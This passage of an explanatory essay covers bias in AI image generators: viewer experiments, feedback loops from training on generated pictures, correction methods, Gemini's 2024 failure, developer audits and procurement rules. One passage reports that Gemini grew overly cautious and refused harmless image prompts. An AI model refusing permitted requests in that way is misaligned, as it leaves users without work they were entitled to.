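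The participants reported that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two had influenced them equally. A reasonable learner needs to know when a source is unreliable, which is hard to judge with generated pictures. The rule above works only if the pictures are a fair sample of the profession. Stable Diffusion XL drew most accountants as men because of its training and settings, so a tenth or hundredth picture from it adds no new information about who works in accounting.

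The fact that viewers learn reasonably from biased pictures therefore excuses the viewers but does not justify the pictures. It also excuses only their beliefs about a profession as a whole. Even if 80% of programmers are men, that figure does not show which of two applicants is the better programmer, so it cannot justify choosing the man.

### Minutes in an experiment, years of other pictures

Of the results reported here, only the implicit test after three days comes from a later session. Glickman and Sharot state that further research must establish how long the effect lasts. A belief that moves by a few points after a handful of pictures could quickly move back when the person meets people who work in the occupation.

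Effects might also build up. Glickman and Sharot saw this happen within one session, though with AI answers instead of pictures. Participants repeatedly judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw the answer of an AI that chose "more sad" too often. Before seeing the AI's answer, participants called about half of the groups more sad at the start, but 61% by the last of six blocks. The figure reached only 55% when participants believed that the AI was another person.

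That last result differs from the AlDahoul team's finding that an AI label made no difference. The tasks may explain why. In the AlDahoul study the AI had only made the pictures, whereas here it answered the same question as the participants, who may have thought it better at the task.

It is uncertain whether the effects of counter-stereotypical examples last as long as those of stereotypical ones. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, people looked at strangers' faces and chose words to describe their characters, with suggestions from a text model. Stereotypical suggestions strengthened people's stereotypes and counter-stereotypical ones reversed them, but the influence of the latter carried over less well. If pictures work the same way, the effect of a few images of women engineers would fade faster than that of a few images of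 men.

Generated pictures also make up only part of what people see. Suppose someone sees 100 pictures of engineers a year, and 20% of the people in them are women, about the share in LAION. If ten of the pictures instead come from a generator that draws 3% women, the share falls to 18.3%. If half of them do, it falls to 11.5%. Ten generated pictures barely change what the person sees, and films, news photographs and colleagues probably matter much more. The effect grows as generated pictures make up a larger share of all pictures. Glickman and Sharot cite an estimate from 2024 or earlier of 15 billion AI-generated images in circulation.

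Exposure to biased images also varies from person to person. Guilbeault explains in Stanford's *Online images speak louder than words when it comes to gender stereotypes* (2024) that search engines adapt to what people upload, download and click on. Someone who clicks on pictures of male bankers is likely to see more of them. An average across all viewers could therefore hide a group that sees almost only such pictures.

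### From a hiring choice to a career

None of these experiments followed people who had seen generated pictures into a course, a job or a promotion, so they don't show that the pictures keep women and minorities out of technology and leadership. The pictures could do so in two ways.

One way biased pictures could reinforce exclusion is by influencing whom employers hire. The peruker experiment comes closest to testing this, but its participants were members of the public making a hypothetical choice between two faces. A test of real hiring would need recruiters, real applicants and a record of whom the recruiters appointed.

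Biased pictures could also influence who applies. The experiments offer even less evidence for this, because they asked participants about other people. None asked women whether they could see themselves as engineers after looking at pictures of men. AlDahoul and colleagues suggest two ways such pictures could discourage women. People judge themselves partly by comparison with others, and awareness of a negative stereotype about one's group can impair performance. They also cite a 2017 article by Steinke on media images of scientists and engineers to support the idea that seeing women in these roles can motivate girls to enter them. Their own experiments did not test any of these effects.

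Guilbeault and colleagues cite two cross-country studies that link stereotypes to women's representation and achievement in science. In one, which covered 66 nations, women's representation in science predicted how strongly people associated science with men. In the other, national stereotypes predicted the gap between the sexes in science and mathematics achievement. Having few women in science may lead people to conclude that science is for men, but that belief may also reduce the number of women who enter it. Neither study examined pictures, so they cannot show how much what people see contributes to the link.

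Evidence about role models would not be enough to show whether generated pictures influence people. A woman engineer who visits a school can answer questions and explain how she got the job, while a generated one has no career to describe and a pupil may not even notice her. Pictures might therefore have no effect even if visits worked, or have an effect over years even if visits failed.

A direct test would also have to be very large. Suppose that 10% of the girls in a school system choose engineering, and that a year of male-dominated pictures lowers this to 9%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, researchers would need about

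7.84 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.09 × 0.91) / 0.01² ≈ 13,500

girls in each of two groups. That is more than four times as many people per group as Gao and colleagues had in all five of their experiments together. Yet a drop of one point would mean a tenth fewer women entering the profession. An effect could thus be large enough to matter to a profession and still be far too small for experiments with a few hundred people to detect.

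## Do generated pictures make later models more biased?

The Gender Equity Policy Institute describes a feedback loop in which the next model learns from a mixture of real pictures and published generated ones. Whether this worsens a skew depends on how many generated pictures the developer collects and how much they differ from the real ones.

### A model of the loop

Let r be the share of women in real pictures of a job, and s the share of the training pictures for that job that come from a generator. Let k be women's share of the generator's output divided by their share of its training pictures. If k is below 1, the generator underrepresents women relative to its training pictures.

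Suppose each new model trains on a fresh mixture, in which the generated pictures come from the previous model. If p is women's share of one model's training pictures, their share for the next model is

next p = (1 − s)r + s × k × p

The first term is the contribution of the real pictures and the second that of the generated ones. After several rounds p stops changing, at

p = (1 − s)r / (1 − sk)

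The first model trains only on real pictures. With invented values of 25% for r, 30% for s and 0.4 for k, women make up 10% of its output. The second model trains on a mixture with 20.5% women, and its output has 8.2%. The training share eventually settles at about 19.9% and the output at about 8.0%. The loop's effect is therefore small compared with that of the first model, which lowers the share of women from 25% to 10%. All the later models together lower it by about two more points, and almost all of that drop comes in the second round.

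The next table keeps r and k the same and changes only the share of generated pictures.

| Generated share of the training pictures | Women in the training pictures | Women in the output |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25.0% | 10.0% |
| 10% | 23.4% | 9.4% |
| 30% | 19.9% | 8.0% |
| 50% | 15.6% | 6.3% |
| 90% | 3.9% | 1.6% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

If k is 1, women stay at 25% however many generated pictures the developer adds to the real ones. In this model, then, reusing generated pictures makes later models more biased only if the generator also amplifies the bias. Even then, women's share settles above zero as long as some real pictures remain in the mixture. It shrinks towards zero only when every training picture is generated, because each round then multiplies it by 0.4. If k were above 1, later models would show more women.

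For engineers in Stable Diffusion 1.4, k was about 0.05, since women were 20.6% of the engineers in the training pictures and 1.0% of those in the output. If 30% of the training pictures were generated, the loop would lower women's share of the output only from 1.0% to 0.7%, because it was already so low. Their share of the training pictures would fall more, from 20.6% to 14.6%, which could affect other models trained on those pictures.

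That value of k comes from neutral prompts. People who post generated pictures online sometimes ask for a woman, and they choose which results to post, so k could be much higher for the pictures that reach the web. But someone who asks for "an engineer" may post the result with that caption. Pictures whose captions leave out gender probably have the most influence on a generator's default, and generated pictures could be unusually common among them.

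### Retraining on a model's own labels

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, proved a similar limit for models that label or complete data. In each round of their loop, people supply m new examples and the latest model supplies n. If each model's bias differs from that of its training data by at most δ, its bias never differs from that of the original human data by more than

(m + n) / m × δ

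The limit is 2δ when half of the new examples come from the model, and 5δ when 80% do. The proof assumes that δ doesn't grow as the dataset grows. In the invented case above, δ is 15 points, the limit is about 21 points, and the drop is 17 points.

They tested this with a model that labels photographs of activities such as cooking, including the gender of the person in each one. For activities where women made up about 70% of the people in the data, the first model labelled 90% of people as female before any feedback. After 16 rounds, this share rose to 95% when the model supplied half of the new labels and 97% when it supplied 80%. For male-dominated activities, the share labelled male also rose. As in the worked example, the first model caused most of the change, adding about 20 points, while the feedback loop added five to seven.

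In another test, half of the pictures showed dogs, and the model's share of "dog" labels rose by less than one percentage point over 90 rounds. This model nearly reproduced the mix in its training data, so the loop had little bias to amplify.

Taori and Hashimoto explain the difference with pictures of health workers. Two-thirds are nurses and one-third are doctors, but nothing in the pictures shows which is which. A model that always gives the likeliest answer will label everyone a nurse, so the next dataset will have no one labeled a doctor. A model that answers "nurse" two-thirds of the time keeps the proportions. Image generators start from random noise, so in principle they behave more like the second model. Strong guidance, which reduces variety, could move them closer to the first.

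In all these experiments, the models fed back only labels or text, so the results cannot show what happens when an image generator is trained on faces made by another.

### Generators that learn from generators

In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) trained chains of generators, each of which learned from pictures made by the one before it. With CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, one gender eventually fell to 0% of the generated faces. Women are the majority in CelebA, so men were probably the group that disappeared. The loop seems to favour whichever group is larger at the start, which in pictures of engineers would be men.

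With FairFace, a collection chosen for its balance of race and gender, the groups stayed balanced even as the pictures deteriorated. But in both chains, the pictures became useless for training other models within about five generations. The researchers used a classifier to label the generated faces and count the groups, and its labels may be unreliable for badly degraded faces.

In the FairFace experiments that retrained only classifiers, the initial generator produced adequate faces for white people but not for the other six racial groups. It had been trained only once, on balanced photographs, with no feedback loop.

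Wyllie and colleagues acknowledge that training only on the previous model's pictures is a worst case. When they used real data for half of the training set, the decline was much slower. They also found that selecting a more balanced set of pictures for each training step helped preserve the smaller groups, though it could not restore groups that the generator rarely produced.

The general name for this decline is model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists three kinds of error that build up over generations. One comes from learning from a limited number of examples, another from a model's inability to represent the data exactly, and the third from imperfect training. The first can remove a small group by chance, even if k is 1 on average. A group that makes up 1% of the pictures of a job will be missing from a random sample of 100 about 37% of the time:

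0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If a group disappears from a sample of pictures by chance, and all later training pictures are generated, it may never return. The risk of this is negligible in a sample of 1,000, so it mainly affects small groups in rarely pictured jobs.

The value of k also depends on the generator's design. In *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025), researchers trained small diffusion models on handwritten digits, 90% of them sixes and 10% nines. The shallowest network nearly reproduced those proportions, while deeper ones generated too many sixes. Deeper models also exaggerated the female majority in a set of faces that was 58% women. Developers who train different models on the same mixture of real and generated pictures could therefore get different results.

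### An experiment that found no consistent increase

Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024), in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, tested the loop on a larger and more realistic collection. They replaced 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of 2.8 million captioned web pictures with pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated from the same captions. They then trained a CLIP-type model on each mixture and compared how well each model handled pictures of different groups.

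As generated pictures replaced real ones in a test of finding the right picture for a text, the gap between age groups widened, the gap between men and women narrowed, and the gap between skin tones stayed the same. Half of all the comparisons had no clear trend.

Chen and colleagues also trained two models that write captions. Gender bias again showed no trend. For skin tone, they measured how much more the models' captions revealed about a person's skin tone than the original captions did. In one model, this score rose from 1.1 to 3.1 as the share of generated images in the training data rose from 0% to 100%. In the other, it was 2.2 at both 0% and 100%.

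They suggest two reasons for the mixed results. The real pictures were already uneven, with about ten times as many lighter-skinned as darker-skinned people in one annotated sample, so adding generated pictures with a similar skew might change little. Stable Diffusion also tended to blur faces in groups, which could have hidden gender and age from models trained on the pictures. Newer generators draw faces much better, so any protection from blurring would have been temporary.

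The prompts are another likely reason, at least for gender. The comparison with LAION showed that Stable Diffusion amplifies very little when its prompts are web captions. So k probably stayed close to 1 in the experiment, and the worked model predicts little change when it does. Pictures made from short prompts such as "an engineer" could have had a larger effect.

The study covered one round of training, on a dataset about 130 times smaller than the original CLIP's, and it did not retrain an image generator. Its results are good evidence that adding generated pictures does not always increase bias. *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations* (2024) reached a similar conclusion over repeated rounds, using classifiers of digits and objects. The change in bias depended on the dataset, the classifier's design and the quality of the generator.

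### How many pictures online are generated?

The effect of the loop also depends on s, which varies widely between collections. It is highest in a stock-photo library, which matters here because such libraries supply many pictures of people at work. According to Shotkit, a photography website, generated pictures made up 2.5% of Adobe Stock's portfolio in their first year there, 15% by May 2024 and 47.85% by April 2025. PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025) reports more than 300 million generated pictures in three years. Photographers took 20 years to upload that many real ones. Both outlets took the 2025 share from the same blog, by photographer Robert Kneschke.

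The shares are lower in the social media samples that researchers have examined. *Synthetic Politics* (2025) classified 12.3% of the pictures in posts about the US election on X as AI-generated, and found that a tenth of the people who shared such pictures accounted for 80% of them. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) found AI imagery in about 25% of top search results on TikTok and 5% on Instagram for chosen hashtags in Spain, Germany and Poland. More than 80% of that imagery looked like photography. Election posts and selected hashtags are not typical of the web, and neither study counted pictures of particular jobs.

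The best web-wide measurement of AI-generated content covers text rather than pictures. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated that 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, after correcting for AI detectors' errors. The share was 11.6% on the most heavily linked sites and 27.5% on the least linked ones, such as those of small businesses. Generated pictures could be more or less common. If they follow the same pattern, a developer who collects pictures from well-known institutions will get a smaller share of generated ones than a developer who collects from the whole web.

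Production figures are easier to find but less useful, because many generated pictures may never have been posted online. *LatentStore* (2026), a paper on storing generated pictures, reports that Adobe's Firefly had made more than 24 billion by mid-2025 and was adding over two billion a month. *We Need Improved Data Curation and Attribution in AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) found that synthetic data of all kinds made up only 0.46% of the material on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, although uploaders labelled it inconsistently.

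Generated pictures can also dominate some subjects without the average showing it. Wyllie and colleagues mention image searches for baby peacocks, where unrealistic AI pictures crowded out photographs of real chicks. The same could happen with jobs that have few real photographs, or with combinations such as a Black woman who works as a network architect.

### Filtering and deliberate reuse

Developers have an incentive to keep their models' output out of later training sets, because training on it can lower a model's quality as well as increase its bias. Taori and Hashimoto describe an early case in which Google researchers began watermarking machine translations because they worried that their translation model would be trained on its own output from the web.

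Watermarks help only if most generated pictures carry one that the developer can detect. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) reports a test on 200 pictures from X made with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. OpenAI's detection tool found the SynthID watermark in 36 (18%) of them and in none of the real pictures it checked. OpenAI was still introducing the watermark at the time, so the rate for newer pictures may be much higher. If filtering removed only 18% of generated pictures, a training set that was 30% generated would still be about 26% generated.

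Developers could also rely on labels supplied by uploaders. Adobe Stock lets buyers exclude generated pictures, but in a thread on Adobe's forum, *Images are overwhelmingly AI generated* (2025), one customer complained in March 2026 that they still got mostly AI-generated illustrations with the filter on. Another option is to use only pictures collected before generators became popular, but these would miss everything that has changed since.

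Filtering can help even if some generated pictures remain in the training data. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) proposes a way to select varied training examples for diffusion models. This method improved picture quality and made the models less prone to copy their training data. The paper also cites theoretical work showing that repeated training on generated data is stable only if a substantial portion of the data is real.

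Some developers add generated data on purpose because they need more examples than they can collect. These developers control k, since they write the prompts and choose the results. When AlDahoul and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion XL on generated pictures of managers, the skew fell because they had balanced the pictures by gender.

### Has the loop affected a released generator?

The experiments show the feedback loop under controlled conditions, with small generators or with models that label and caption images. None measured it in a product that people use.

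The loop cannot explain why the first versions of Stable Diffusion produced so few images of women engineers. Their developers trained them on web pictures collected before image generators were widely used, so the data contained very little generated material. Later releases also don't show the steady worsening that a strong loop might produce. In the test by Gupta and Brown, the skew towards men increased through XL and then decreased in 3 Medium. But the releases also differed in design and training data, and changes in either could have hidden an effect of the loop or produced a similar one.

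To measure that effect, a developer would have to estimate how many generated pictures its training set contains, train one model with them and another with real pictures in their place, and compare the demographics of the people in each model's output. The developer would also have to match the captions, because a difference in how they mention gender could change which gender a model generates by default, even if both sets contained the same share of women.

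## Can developers correct the skew, and what should they aim for?

Developers can make an image generator draw almost any mix of people. It is harder to apply that mix only to the prompts it suits, and people disagree about what the mix should be.

### Changing the training data

One remedy is to change what the generator learns from. A developer who has too few pictures of women engineers can make each one count more during training. If r is women's share of the pictures of a job and t is the target share, each picture of a woman has to count this many times as much as a picture of a man:

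weight = t(1 − r) / (r(1 − t))

Women were 20.6% of the engineers in the LAION sample, so their pictures would need a weight of about 3.9 for an even split. A group that makes up 1% of the pictures would need a weight of 99. With weights that large, a generator might copy the same few pictures of women instead of learning to draw women engineers in general. OpenAI found that DALL·E 2 sometimes reproduced pictures from its training data, and traced this to pictures that appeared there many times.

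Corrections to the data have had modest results so far. OpenAI used reweighting only to undo the imbalance its filters had added. Balancing the data for CLIP models reduced the largest gender gaps by 12–28%. Because many captions mention gender when the person is a woman, developers would probably have to rewrite captions as well as rebalance the data.

Changing the data also requires retraining the model, which is expensive, so developers have often adjusted prompts instead. In *Rendering misrepresentation*, Baum and Villasenor (2024) considered it an open question whether adjusting prompts would be enough or whether developers would address the lack of diversity in the data.

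### Correcting the prompt out of sight

In July 2022 OpenAI changed DALL·E 2 so that its pictures of people would better reflect the world's population. According to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, the change applied when a prompt described a person, such as "firefighter", without giving a race or gender. The company did not explain how it worked. A simple method that needs no retraining would be to add a word such as "woman" or "Black" to some prompts before they reach the generator.

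In OpenAI's internal evaluation, users were 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. The company gave no starting figure, so the rise could have been from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%.

The change may have made DALL·E 2 less accurate. NBC News' *No quick fix* reports that Max Woolf, a data scientist at BuzzFeed who had early access, noticed the same day that the updated model followed written prompts less closely. Other testers had the same trouble and suspected the diversity technique. It could be the cause, since hidden words would weaken the effect of the ones the user typed, but OpenAI may have changed other things at the same time.

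### Asking for diversity openly

Users can also ask for diversity in their prompts. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* tested this with five models and five roles: chief executive, software engineer, nurse, teacher and athlete. For each role, every model made ten pictures from a neutral prompt, such as "A CEO in an office", and ten from a prompt that explicitly called for diversity. At least two people labelled each picture.

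The table shows the two roles closest to technology and leadership. Each cell gives the share for the neutral prompt, then the share for the prompt that included a request for diversity. The racial shares count only people labelled Asian, Black or white.

| Model | Women among chief executives | Women among software engineers | White people among chief executives | White people among software engineers |
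|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 70% → 100% | 60% → 100% | 10% → 40% | 0% → 0% |
| Imagen 4.0 | 50% → 90% | 0% → 90% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 10% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 56% → 33% | 0% → 43% | 100% → 60% | 70% → 33% |
| Stable Diffusion XL Turbo | 0% → 60% | 0% → 30% | 100% → 0% | 30% → 0% |
| Grok-2 Image | 0% → 100% | 0% → 100% | 90% → 30% | 90% → 0% |

The researchers conclude that some models diversify while others overcorrect, but their full results are more discouraging. Across all 25 combinations of model and role, asking for diversity raised women's average share from 52% to 75%, but the combinations were still about as far from an even split on average (36.6 points, down from 37.0). A perfectly balanced generator would be about 12 points off by chance in sets of ten. Asking for diversity often turned a set of men into a set of women, and six of the seven sets that were already all women stayed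 that way.

An average like the starting figure of 52% can also hide skew within individual roles. With neutral prompts, four of the five models drew only women as nurses and only men as software engineers, so an audit that pooled the roles would have found those models fairly balanced.

A likely reason for the overcorrection is that each picture showed only one person, so no single picture could show a mix of people. The models seem to have treated the instruction as a request for someone other than a white man, and they responded to it the same way nearly every time. Getting a mix requires varying the instruction from one picture to the next.

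### Steering and tuning to a chosen mix

Fair Diffusion, by Friedrich and colleagues, adjusts the picture while the generator is making it. As AlDahoul and colleagues summarise it, the method adds a fairness term to ordinary guidance and requires no new training. In simplified form, each noise-removal step becomes

steered estimate = guided estimate + v × (estimate for "woman" − estimate for "man")

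A positive v pushes the picture towards a woman and a negative v towards a man. Choosing the sign at random for each picture, with equal odds, should give a roughly even split, and changing the odds would change the mix. The user has to supply the fairness instructions, and AlDahoul and colleagues point out that the method's original tests on professions covered only gender. A related method, ITI-GEN, learns a short code for each group and attaches it to the prompt. AlDahoul and colleagues found that ITI-GEN failed on more complicated requests, such as a person with green hair and eyeglasses.

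Their own system, SDXL-Inc, uses twelve versions of Stable Diffusion XL that they tuned for different combinations of race and gender. Each version adds a small set of adjustable numbers to the original network, which takes much less computation than retraining all of it. The researchers tuned the versions on pictures of 21 professions and left 11 others out of the tuning to test whether the correction would carry over to them. For each prompt, the system picks a version at random, with probabilities that match the mix the user has chosen.

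When the target was an even split, SDXL-Inc came very close to it. Across eight professions and eight descriptions such as "intelligent" and "criminal", the standard deviation of the gender shares fell from 40.3 to 2.7, where 0 would mean an even split every time. For the other 24 professions, it fell to 1.0. The correction also worked for the descriptions, which had not appeared in the tuning. A simpler method, which used the text model GPT-4 alongside Stable Diffusion XL, also greatly reduced gender and racial skews.

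Precise control has side effects. The original model drew half of firefighters as Black, so an even split among six groups cuts the Black share to about a sixth. The pictures used for tuning came from Stable Diffusion XL, so the twelve versions could inherit its tendency to draw people of the same race alike. AlDahoul and colleagues built a separate model to address that. Because the random choice of version doesn't depend on the prompt, a request for a medieval English king would presumably produce a ruler of random race and gender.

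### What went wrong with Gemini

Google's Gemini chatbot made that kind of mistake after Google added the ability to generate images of people in early February 2024. Within three weeks, users were sharing pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and complaining that Gemini apparently refused to draw white people, according to Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024). Google suspended the feature on 22 February.

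Prabhakar Raghavan, then the senior vice president in charge of Google Search, gave the company's explanation the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world, and someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive.

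A simple rule could produce the first fault. Suppose a system varies race and gender whenever a prompt specifies neither. This works for "a firefighter", but the system would also vary the race and gender of "a German soldier in 1943", although most of those soldiers were white men. A system that checks only for demographic words can't distinguish a prompt that leaves race and gender open from one that implies them through context. Raghavan did not describe Google's tuning in detail, and it may have been more elaborate than this.

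Google attributed the refusals to a different cause, Gemini's excessive caution about some requests. Raghavan wrote that the company had not wanted Gemini to refuse to draw any group. The complaints about missing white people may therefore reflect both this caution and too much variety in other pictures.

Michigan Public (2024) reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the results "completely unacceptable" in a note to staff and promised structural changes, new product guidelines, a better launch process and more testing. Later that year, Google restored the ability to generate pictures of people with a new model, Imagen 3, at first only in English and for some paying users. Google's *New in Gemini* credits technical improvements, better evaluation sets, clear product principles and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. It contains no demographic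 figures or description of the mix of people Google aims for.

According to Baum and Villasenor, some products in that period still showed too little variety, while others added it where it didn't belong. A generator could achieve both variety and accuracy, varying its firefighters and still drawing Vikings accurately, if it can identify which prompts leave room for variety.

### What developers publish about their pictures

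OpenAI has tested for both kinds of error. Its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) compares the image generator built into GPT-4o with the older DALL·E 3. The company ran each prompt, such as "a happy person" or "a doctor", 20 times. The table shows the results for pictures showing only one person.

| | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% |
| White people | 90% | 67% |
| Black people | 0% | 19% |
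| East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian people | 7% | 4% |
| Latino people | 1% | 5% |
| Prompts that produced both men and women | 35% | 46% |
| Prompts that produced more than one race | 52% | 85% |

The sixth row says more about stereotypes than the first. More than half of the prompts (54%) gave GPT-4o pictures of only one gender in 20 attempts. If every prompt had had the same 79% chance of producing a man, that would have happened about 1% of the time:

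0.79²⁰ ≈ 0.009

The gender shown therefore depended heavily on the prompt, with some prompts producing only men and others presumably only women. Contreras's test of GPT Image 1 found a similar divide between jobs stereotyped as male and female. Such uniform results are hard to defend as realistic, because women are 18.5% of US programmers, and at that rate a set of 20 pictures would include at least one woman 98% of the time.

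GPT-4o's greater racial variety came mostly from drawing more Black people. It drew Asian people less often than DALL·E 3 did, and 5% of the people it drew were Latino, a quarter of the Latino share of US workers.

OpenAI also tested prompts that specify who should appear, such as "the founding fathers". The people in the images matched expectations 97% of the time for GPT-4o and 92% for DALL·E 3. The newer model, GPT-4o, was both more varied and more accurate about history. This is encouraging, but OpenAI wrote the test and didn't report the number of prompts.

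Figures for the same model can conflict. OpenAI found that 90% of the people DALL·E 3 generated were white, but *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* found that most were Asian in each of the five roles it tested, even with neutral prompts. The two tests may have used DALL·E 3 through products that rewrite prompts differently.

In 2025 OpenAI said it planned to add more varied examples to the last stage of training. Its later documents don't show whether this worked. The *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, published in April, contains no demographic figures, and neither does the September card for Images 2.5. Both concentrate on blocking prohibited content, such as sexual or violent pictures. Images 2.6 followed in November, and the summary of its card on the company's *Deployment safety* page lists capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and provenance. The most detailed demographic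 figures OpenAI has released thus describe a model from early 2025. *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) puts the company's output at 4 billion pictures a week.

### Four possible targets

OpenAI has changed its aim. In 2022 it wanted the people in its images to reflect the world's population, which, taken literally, would have made most of them Asian. In 2025 it said that no single balance was "correct" and that it eventually wanted images to suit each user's location.

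The choice of target makes a large difference for chief executives. The table shows who would appear in 20 pictures under different targets. The even racial split uses AlDahoul and colleagues' six groups.

| Target | Women | White people |
|---|---|---|
| Even split | 10 | 3 |
| US chief executives in 2025 | 7 | 17 |
| LAION training pictures | 3 | – |
| Fortune 500 chief executives in 2018 | 1 | – |

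Women made up 5.3% of the chief executives in images generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the model meets only the last target.

Supporters of an even split can argue that a user who asks for "a chief executive" wants a picture rather than a survey of the profession, and that nothing about the job requires a man. They can add that any other split favours some people because others like them got the job before. Experiments also suggest that more balanced pictures lead people to choose women more often for unfamiliar jobs. With an even split, the developer also doesn't have to choose a country, a year or a definition of the job.

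But an even split can hide exclusion. Someone who sees ten women among 20 chief executives would not learn that men hold two-thirds of these posts, and might conclude that nothing remains to be fixed. If an electronics company where one engineer in ten is a woman advertised with generated pictures in which half the engineers are women, it would mislead the women it was trying to attract. Wartime publicity about women in technical jobs had the same weakness. An even racial split is also unrealistic, because no country's population is divided equally among six groups.

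Images that match the workforce avoid misleading anyone about who does the job. Outsiders can check them against official statistics, and the developer doesn't have to decide what society ought to look like. Matching the workforce would also be a large correction for many current models. In images from four releases of Stable Diffusion, women made up at most 3% of programmers, so matching the US figure of 18.5% would increase their share at least sixfold.

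The objection to matching these statistics is that they include the results of past exclusion. Black people are 12.7% of US workers but 5.6% of chief executives. A generator that matched the second figure would show a Black person in about one of every 18 pictures of chief executives, and that share would rise only after companies appointed more Black chief executives. If such pictures discourage applicants or influence employers, they help keep the real share low. The developer must also choose which country's workforce to match.

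Some developers might prefer to reproduce the proportions in the training data without adding any skew. The best argument for this is that the company doesn't impose its politics on millions of users, and people can use the output to study what the web contains. However, those proportions already reflect choices by photographers, search engines and the developer's own filters. They are also hard to define. Women's share of the engineers in the data roughly halves when only images whose captions don't mention gender are counted, and a developer trying to match the data could aim for either figure. Outsiders also can't check whether a commercial model's output matches its training data.

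Fitting images to the user's context makes them more useful. A school in Lagos that wants a poster of an engineer has little use for one based on the makeup of the American workforce, and a historian needs an accurate picture of Vikings. Google and OpenAI both say that context should matter. But a system can only guess at context from the prompt, the user's location or their past requests. If it draws few women engineers wherever few women are engineers, it is still matching the workforce, just with local figures. This approach would also be difficult to audit, because different users would get different pictures from the same prompt.

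These disagreements matter less for women in programming. Matching an even split, the US workforce or the LAION pictures would require far more women than Stable Diffusion now produces, so its developer could start correcting before anyone agrees on a target. Race is harder to correct because the targets conflict. For chief executives, an even split between racial groups would make about 17% of the people shown white, while matching the US workforce would make 85% white, so moving the images towards one target would move them away from the other.

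Developers can leave the choice of target to users, as SDXL-Inc does, or to the institutions that buy the product, as Mucher and colleagues do in their audit method. Developers still need a default for users who type "engineer" without choosing a target.

### Rules on federal purchases, and European law

The US federal government has made bias correction an issue in its own purchases. President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, tells agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. It cites a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings in pictures, evidently a reference to Gemini. Under the order, developers may not deliberately build ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

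Under that exception, a user who openly asks for a diverse set of engineers seems to be within the rules. A developer that adds "Black" or "woman" to prompts without showing users is in a weaker position. The truth-seeking principle clearly counts against historically inaccurate images of Vikings, but it offers little guidance on a prompt for "an engineer", which has no single correct picture.

The order took more than a year to reach ordinary contracts. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, drafted a contract clause for AI. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to parts of it, including the "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The GSA then issued the clause with some of the changes industry groups had requested, effective 19 October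 2026 (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). The Pentagon issued its own purchasing guidance in support of the two principles that month (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

It is unclear how far these rules cover images. The order is about language models, and *GSA's draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms* (Robles, 2026) described the July draft as an overhaul of how the government buys them. The rules could cover a chatbot that also generates images, such as GPT-4o, but might not cover a separate image generator. They also apply only to what the government buys, although a company may prefer to sell everyone the same product.

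An American public agency that went the other way and demanded an even racial split would run into the constitutional limits on racial balancing.

The European Union's AI Act sets no target for who appears in generated pictures. It requires providers to mark such pictures as artificial, which could help developers keep them out of later training data. Its rules against biased training data apply to systems it classifies as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants. Drawing every engineer as a man would not by itself put an image generator in that class.
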